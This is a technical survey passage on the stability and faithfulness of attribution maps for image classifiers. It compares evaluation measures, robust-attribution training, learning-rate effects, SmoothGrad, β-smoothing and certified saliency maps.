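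Guided backpropagation nevertheless scored well in the ImageNet comparison by Yeh and colleagues. Its infidelity was 0.15, against 0.25 for the gradient, and its smoothed version had the lowest sensitivity, 0.41. A map that outlines the object may predict the effect of deleting squares fairly well regardless of the network's weights, because deleting part of the object usually lowers the output.

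A method can pass the randomisation test without explaining anything, as random scores would if their seed were based on the weights. The result also depends on the similarity measure. When Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50, smoothing the gradient lowered the signed correlation between old and new maps from 0.17 to 0.10 but raised the absolute correlation from 0.57 to 0.62. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the data matter too, using images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test, because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a randomised one. Its original failure therefore shows that its maps can be insensitive to the weights on ordinary photographs, where the object that matters is often also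 the most conspicuous.

### Testing the measures

Because the tests disagree, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) evaluate the tests themselves in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. In one example, the gradient was the most faithful of three methods by one deletion-based test and the least faithful by another. Their software, MetaQuantus, disturbs the input or the network's weights. After a slight disturbance that leaves the prediction unchanged, a good test should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. After a disturbance strong enough to change the prediction, its scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages these four results into an overall score from 0 to 1.

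The table gives results for ImageNet. The last two columns each contain two values, because one test disturbs the inputs and the other the weights.

| Measure | Overall | Methods keep their rank after a slight disturbance | Score gets worse after a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
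| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0.62 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |

Faithfulness correlation is the deletion measure from Bhatt and colleagues. The ImageNet test compared three attribution methods, so random rankings would agree a third of the time, and rankings from this measure agreed no more often than that. Kiourti and colleagues used the same measure in their study, where SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity. Averages over many images may be steadier than rankings on single images, but this apparent trade-off between robustness and fidelity still depends on a noisy measure. Pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks the output, was much more consistent.

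Maximum sensitivity ranked methods consistently, but it barely responded to damage in the expected way. In one of the two tests, the maps scored as less stable after a strong disturbance in only 2 per cent of cases. This is a defect if robustness is supposed to indicate a good explanation, but not if the measure is meant only to show how much maps move, since a scrambled network may well have smoother gradients.

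No measure came close to an overall score of 1, but even a sound one might not, because one of the four results behind the score is an average $p$-value, which is about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. A useless measure that gave every map the same score could reach an overall score of 0.5, because its scores and ranking would never change, and this would put it ahead of faithfulness correlation. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only whether a measure is reliable. Nobody can check whether it measures faithfulness without the correct explanations.

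### An attempt to gain both properties

A variant of Integrated Gradients from November 2026 aims for stability without a loss of fidelity. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also move from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step $k$, they divide the change in output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)},\qquad w_i^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

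Here $g_i$ is the derivative for feature $i$ at that step. A low temperature $\tau$ gives almost all the credit to the steepest feature, while a high one spreads it evenly and returns to the uninformative map with equal scores. Myana and colleagues proved that the changing weights' contribution to the map's movement has an upper bound proportional to $1/\tau$. The proof assumes that the network's gradient changes gradually, and it doesn't identify the best temperature. They chose $\tau=3$ by experiment because fidelity peaked at intermediate values.

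For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, this temperature gives the attribution map $(0.58,\,0.42)$ at $(1,\,0.99)$. Swapping the numbers moves the map by 0.23, compared with 1.41 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But the map is still $(0.58,\,0.42)$ at $(1,\,0.1)$, where the Shapley value of the second number is only 0.05.

The table shows results for ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as the tester restores pixels in order of their attribution scores. IDGI, an earlier variant, divides the credit in proportion to the squared derivatives.

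| Method | Insertion score (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity | Relative change in map per relative change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.14 | 102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.69 | 30 |
| IDGI | 0.49 | 0.010 | 19 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.49 | 0.00009 | 1.1 |

Greater stability doesn't always reduce fidelity. On all six ImageNet networks in the paper's main tables, IDGI had lower maximum sensitivity and a higher insertion score than Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad also had lower maximum sensitivity than Integrated Gradients on all six, but its insertion score was lower. Over all the experiments, the new method was on average about 47 times more stable than the next best, but its average lead in fidelity on ImageNet was only 0.44 per cent.

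The factor of 47 probably overstates the gain. Maximum sensitivity favours methods with small scores, while the fidelity tests use only the ranking of the pixels. Measuring relative change doesn't fully solve this, because adding the same large number to every score would make the relative change smaller. A softmax over many thousands of pixels has a similar effect when $\tau$ is large compared with the squared derivatives, because the weights are then all small and nearly equal. On the transformer ViT-Base, the method's lead over the next best was about 31-fold in maximum sensitivity but only 1.4-fold in relative change. Comparing pixel rankings before and after a perturbation would be fairer.

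After rescaling, the map matched the outlines of objects about 24 per cent better than the next best method, so it is more than a fainter copy of older maps. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, its correctness score was within 1.5 per cent of the best method's. But Myana and colleagues warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Networks with planted reasoning

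To settle whether more robust attribution methods are also more accurate, researchers would need networks whose reasoning they had built in and verified, and would have to measure both properties on the same pairs of inputs. They would then know how much the correct map changes between the two inputs, and could penalise a method if its map changes too little as well as too much.

Several experiments use part of this design. Yeh and colleagues combined a picture of a bird or frog with a caption and trained one network to rely on the picture and another on the caption. They checked that this had worked by showing each network one half at a time. The caption network, for example, was right 98 per cent of the time with the caption alone and 50 per cent with the picture alone. Sixteen people then saw the maps and guessed which half each network used.

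| Map | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

With 32 guesses per method, the first three methods differ by one correct guess each, and all three are close to chance. Smoothing reduced infidelity by almost a third but did not help people find the planted evidence. The last map had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues computed it by deleting the same two halves that people had to choose between.

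*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) plants shortcuts in training data and compares ways of training networks to ignore them. One of these methods could make predictions more robust to changes in the shortcut while making the explanations less faithful. This result concerns robust predictions rather than robust maps, but it is another reason not to infer fidelity from a different desirable property.

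Planting a clue isn't enough, since a network may use it in an unforeseen way. Hedström and colleagues point out that only perfect knowledge of the model gives correct explanations. Even with that knowledge, more than one map can be correct. For a network that simply outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient and the Shapley values give different maps, both correct. The benchmark's designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the map should describe the response to a small change or the effect of removing a feature.

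## Repairing the network or repairing the explanation

Each account of why attributions are unstable suggests its own remedy. Researchers who think a changed map accurately reflects the network retrain the network so that its gradient changes direction less sharply. Those who need steadier explanations of an existing network smooth the map instead. Those who agree with Kamath and colleagues that the problem lies in how maps are compared can change the metric and keep the same network and maps.

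### Training against attribution attacks

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) treat attributions as facts about a network's behaviour. They conclude that "a model with brittle attribution can never be trusted", even if its attribution maps are correct, and they change how the network is trained.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise a loss $\ell$, which is high when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. Chen and colleagues add a penalty:

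$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\tilde x\in N(x)}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde x)\|_1\Big]$$

$\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde x)$ applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the training image $x$ as the baseline and a nearby image $\tilde x$ as the input. The norm adds up the absolute values of the scores, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Each training step first runs an attack to find an $\tilde x$ with a large penalty, then updates the network's weights to reduce that penalty.

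If the scores kept their signs, they would add up to $\ell(\tilde x)-\ell(x)$ by completeness. With $\lambda=1$, the objective would then be the highest loss near $x$, which standard adversarial training minimises. Taking absolute values prevents the scores from cancelling. If one feature raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the loss doesn't change, but the penalty is 6. The two objectives coincide in a one-layer classifier, because the worst perturbation moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no scores cancel.

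The table shows the top-$k$ intersection of Integrated Gradients maps after Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. The combined version minimises the sum of the loss at $\tilde x$ and the attribution penalty.

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Combined | Accuracy, ordinary → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% | 63% | 72% | 99.2% → 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% | 46% | 72% | 90.9% → 85.4% |
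| Traffic signs | 54% | 69% | 74% | 98.6% → 95.7% |
| Flowers | 8% | 56% | 66% | 86.8% → 82.4% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for 48 of the 58 points gained on the flowers, while most of the gain on Fashion-MNIST comes from the attribution penalty. But the optimisation did not work well. In the version without the adversarial term, the ordinary loss on MNIST ended near 1 while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training also became unstable in deeper networks, which Chen and colleagues linked to the second derivatives it requires.

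Studies disagree on how much adversarial training helps by itself. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked gradient maps on MNIST and measured how much the top quarter of the pixels overlapped before and after the attack. The overlap was 58.5 per cent for an adversarially trained network and 57.3 per cent for an ordinary one. Training directly against attribution attacks raised it above 80 per cent. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training made attributions more robust on smaller datasets, but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it did help on Imagenette, with photographs at the usual ImageNet size, so large images alone do not remove the benefit.

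A simpler way to discourage curvature is to penalise the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Chen and colleagues showed that such penalties are a special case of their objective, in which a single gradient at $x$ replaces the integral. On Imagenette, this penalty gave Mehrpanah and colleagues their most accurate networks, but training took about four times as long. On CIFAR-10, it raised the gradient sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.57. A shorter gradient is not necessarily steadier. For example, dividing a logit by ten makes its gradient ten times shorter everywhere but doesn't change the angle between the gradients at any two inputs.

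### Smooth networks and methods that remove features

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, make a similar case for smooth networks when the explanation comes from removing features. The limit that Lin and colleagues proved for Shapley values requires the network to be Lipschitz continuous. Khan and colleagues require this only for most pairs of nearby data points:

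$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le L\|x-\tilde x\|\ \big|\ \|x-\tilde x\|\le r\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

They call the corresponding probability for maps the explainer's astuteness:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\big[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|\le\lambda\|x-\tilde x\|\ \big|\ \|x-\tilde x\|\le r\,\big]$$

By their theorem, SHAP's astuteness at $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, the same factor as in Lin and colleagues' limit, is at least $1-\beta$ for some $\beta\ge\alpha$. Each Shapley score averages differences between two outputs, so if each output changes by at most $L$ times the input distance, the score changes by at most $2L$ times that distance. Combining the scores of all $d$ features multiplies this bound by $\sqrt d$.

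The weak point is the relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A network can be smooth on real inputs and erratic on inputs with missing features, and Shapley values depend on its behavior on both. Khan and colleagues state that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when inputs containing zeros are very rare in the data. But if such inputs are rare, $\alpha$ gives almost no information about how the network behaves on them.

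The experiments used four-layer networks with strict, loose or no limits on the weight matrices. With stricter limits, the maps reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller $\lambda$. Some of this gain may come from scale, since shrinking a network's output shrinks $L$ and every Shapley score but leaves the ranking of the features unchanged. The tests that compared astuteness with the predicted bounds used a broad neighbourhood, with $r$ set to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as similar.

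Khan and colleagues also describe an instability in LIME that retraining the network cannot remove. For tabular data, LIME usually sorts each feature's values into bins before fitting its linear model, so two incomes a cent apart can fall into different bins and get different explanations, however smooth the network is.

### A higher learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training can produce steadier gradient maps without any penalty if the learning rate is high enough. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the weights move at each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples. The argument has three steps:

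1. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$, a step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $|1-\eta h|$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last. SGD can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat as a function of the weights, with a total curvature of at most about $2/\eta$.
2. A network that responds weakly to its weights also responds weakly to its inputs, because the first layer multiplies the two together. For a single neuron $f=g(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,x$ with respect to the weights and $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$ with respect to the input, so

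$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|w\|^2}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2=\|\nabla_w f\|^2$$

3. In deeper networks, an inequality takes the place of this equation, and a factor $c(x)$ adds up similar ratios over the layers. Combining it with the first step limits the average input curvature to about $2/(\eta\,c(x))$.

For ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers $2/\eta$ from 400 to 4. The argument assumes that training has nearly converged and that $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, $c(x)$ rose with the learning rate, and the maps became steadier well before convergence. The argument does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight.

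The proof has two gaps. First, it shows only that an upper limit on curvature falls, and the curvature itself may not fall with it. Mehrpanah and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that the curvature lies closer to its limit at high learning rates, but that works against their conclusion. Second, the derivation ignores changes in the gradients of the individual logits. In a two-class network, the curvature it does include can change the length of the log-probability's gradient but not its direction, and their sensitivity measure records only changes in direction.

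The experiments are therefore the better evidence. The table gives accuracy and gradient sensitivity on Imagenette. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In the last two rows, a smooth function replaces ReLU. The ResNet uses softplus, and the transformer uses GELU, which is similar.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
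|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth function from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth function after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate matched the gradient penalty in about a quarter of the training time. With the transformer, a single high rate made training diverge. Mehrpanah and colleagues traced the divergence to the final classification layer and gave that layer a tenth of the rate used elsewhere.

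The high learning rate also improved accuracy by six points on both networks. A developer tuning the rate for accuracy would probably have chosen the high one, so testing low-rate networks may make well-tuned networks look more fragile than they are.

Results on smaller images were mixed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high rate lowered gradient sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but raised the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14 and of DeepLIFT from 0.06 to 0.13. On STL10, a small transformer improved only from 0.69 to 0.65. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch and left full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

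### Why attention maps gain less

Softmax makes the attention weights in a transformer add up to 1. Their entropy measures how evenly they are spread and is highest when all patches get equal weight. Suppose there are two patches and entropy is kept high enough that each weight stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest change is then from $(0.4,\,0.6)$ to $(0.6,\,0.4)$, a Euclidean distance of 0.28. If the weights can range from 0 to 1, the largest distance is 1.41.

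A higher learning rate enlarges the matrices that produce the attention weights, which allows lower entropy and therefore larger changes. This argument, too, concerns only an upper limit, so low entropy does not guarantee large changes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether the normalisation was responsible by replacing softmax with a version whose weights need not add up to 1. The table shows sensitivity on Imagenette at the low and high learning rates. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention back through the layers.

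| Attention map | With softmax | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradient | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 1.01 |

With softmax, the higher rate helped none of the five maps. Without normalisation it helped three, which supports the explanation. But the unnormalised network was often less stable at the lower rate, and even after improving, its last-layer map was more sensitive than the softmax map was at either rate. The paper labels the softmax network inconsistently, as both ViT-B/16 and a smaller transformer, so comparisons between the two networks are less certain than those within each. The gains also appeared only with GELU in the attention layers, and the change to the network rules out reusing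 pretrained weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the change as a test of the cause rather than a finished remedy.

Softmax does not always prevent the gain. In a small softmax transformer on CIFAR-10, the higher rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention from 0.91 to 0.00, but raised the sensitivity of rollout from 0.70 to 0.77.

### Smoothing only the explanation

SmoothGrad leaves the network as it is and averages its gradients over noisy copies of the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that if the network's gradient is never longer than $M$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then moving the input changes this average by at most $M/(2\sigma)$ times the distance moved.

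That constant is slightly too small. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, $M=1$, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the limit is 5. But moving from $(1,\,0.99)$ to $(0.99,\,1)$ shifts the SmoothGrad map 5.6 times as far as the input. A limit that does hold is

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{M}{\sigma}\,\|x-\tilde x\|_2$$

which allows a factor of 8.0 in this case. The main conclusion of Agarwal and colleagues survives the correction: doubling the noise halves the limit, whatever the number of features.

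They also proved that, with enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as a version of LIME that doesn't sort input values into bins and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on the same noisy copies. A SmoothGrad map therefore contains the slopes of the best linear approximation to the network across all the noisy copies, which may differ greatly from the network's slopes at the original input.

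Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative called β-smoothing. The original network makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus in place of ReLU produces the map. A value of $\beta$ around 1 worked well in their experiments. For a single neuron, they proved that this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot(x-\varepsilon))\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x)$$

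The standard deviation of the noise is about $1.8/\beta$. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the ordinary gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between $x=-0.1$ and $x=0.1$. With β-smoothing at $\beta=1$, the gradient rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. The equivalence between β-smoothing and SmoothGrad does not extend to deeper networks, although their maps look similar there. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

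When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the maps of manipulated images became more like the original maps for all the attribution methods they tested. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful than attacks on ordinary maps. However, for most methods the attacks on smoothed maps ran for only a third as many steps, so longer attacks might have worked better.

The softplus copy can differ greatly from the network it is supposed to explain. Take the two-unit version of the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$:

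| | At $(1,\,0.99)$ | At $(0.99,\,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the softplus copy, $\beta=1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Original gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient of the softplus copy | (0.50, 0.23) | (0.50, 0.23) |

The smoothed map hardly changes, but it assigns the first number more than twice as much credit as the second, although the original function depends on both in the same way. SmoothGrad avoids this error because it depends only on the function, not on how the hidden units compute it.

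When Mehrpanah and colleagues switched their trained ResNet-50 to softplus with $\beta=1$, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes, while its gradient maps became almost perfectly steady. β-smoothing would not affect the accuracy of the deployed network, but its map would describe a copy whose accuracy is no better than chance. Before relying on such a map, a user should at least check that the copy predicts the same class as the deployed network.

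### Certificates for maps

Levine and colleagues compute a certificate for smoothed maps, a number of top features that is guaranteed to survive any perturbation up to a given size. They scale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and average them over noisy copies. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the averaged scores of two pixels, pixel $i$ stays ahead of pixel $j$ under every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to $\rho$, provided that

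$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ \ge\ h_j$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\rho$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, a pixel with a score of 0.90 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.78 or less.

Comparing two ranks gives a guarantee for the whole top-$k$ set. Suppose $k=100$ and the pixel ranked 80th has a large enough lead over the one ranked 120th. Then at least 80 of the original top 100 must remain in the top 100. If fewer remained, at least 21 new pixels would have entered. Only 19 pixels rank from 101st to 119th, so at least one newcomer would have come from 120th place or lower and overtaken one of the original top 80, which the lead rules out.

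This method guarantees almost nothing for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone requires a lead of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies reduces the sampling error, but the bounds are still too weak, probably because dividing by the highest score leaves most pixels with small, similar values.

Levine and colleagues therefore give 1 to the highest-scored pixels in each noisy copy, such as the top tenth, and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it is in the top tenth. The method also guarantees that, with many copies and a very small perturbation, any pixel that is in the top tenth in at least half the copies stays in the top fifth.

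These certificates cover very small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ImageNet results use $\rho=0.03$, about a fiftieth of the distance produced by shifting every colour value by 1/255. A map can also withstand attacks without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of the new method withstood attacks much better than SmoothGrad, but no better than averaging squared gradients, for which the certificates were unsatisfactory.

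### Which repair answers which question

Retraining the network makes attribution maps more stable without changing the attribution method, and smoothing the maps does so without changing the network. Neither result shows whether the network or the attribution method caused the instability. Smoothing would stabilize a map even if the original had correctly followed a sharp change in the network's behavior.

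Retraining the network cannot help explain a loan refusal that has already happened. The explanation has to describe the network that made the decision, and a retrained one might have approved the loan. A smoothed attribution map can help if the noise added to the input resembles changes the borrower could make, such as a slightly higher income. Gaussian noise makes less sense for a count such as the number of children.

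A hospital choosing software has more freedom because it can select a smoother network before using it on patients. The doctor then gets predictions and explanations from the same network. The hospital would have to test the retrained network's diagnoses again, since two networks with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. If the hospital cannot replace the network, smoothing the explanation over noise that matches the scanner's would show the doctor which regions matter across repeated scans of the same tissue.

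A developer looking for bugs needs the unsmoothed map as well as the smoothed one. If the two differ greatly, either the network's response changes sharply near that input or a softplus copy of the network no longer behaves like the original.

The two repairs can sometimes be combined. Since a SmoothGrad map exactly describes the network's average output over noisy copies, an operator could also use that average to make the predictions. The map would then be steady and accurately describe the system making the predictions, but each prediction would require running the network many times. Training with softplus from the start also gives steadier maps that describe the network making the predictions, without the repeated runs. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet-50, it steadied the gradient maps as much as the high learning rate did, and accuracy was two points lower than with ordinary training.
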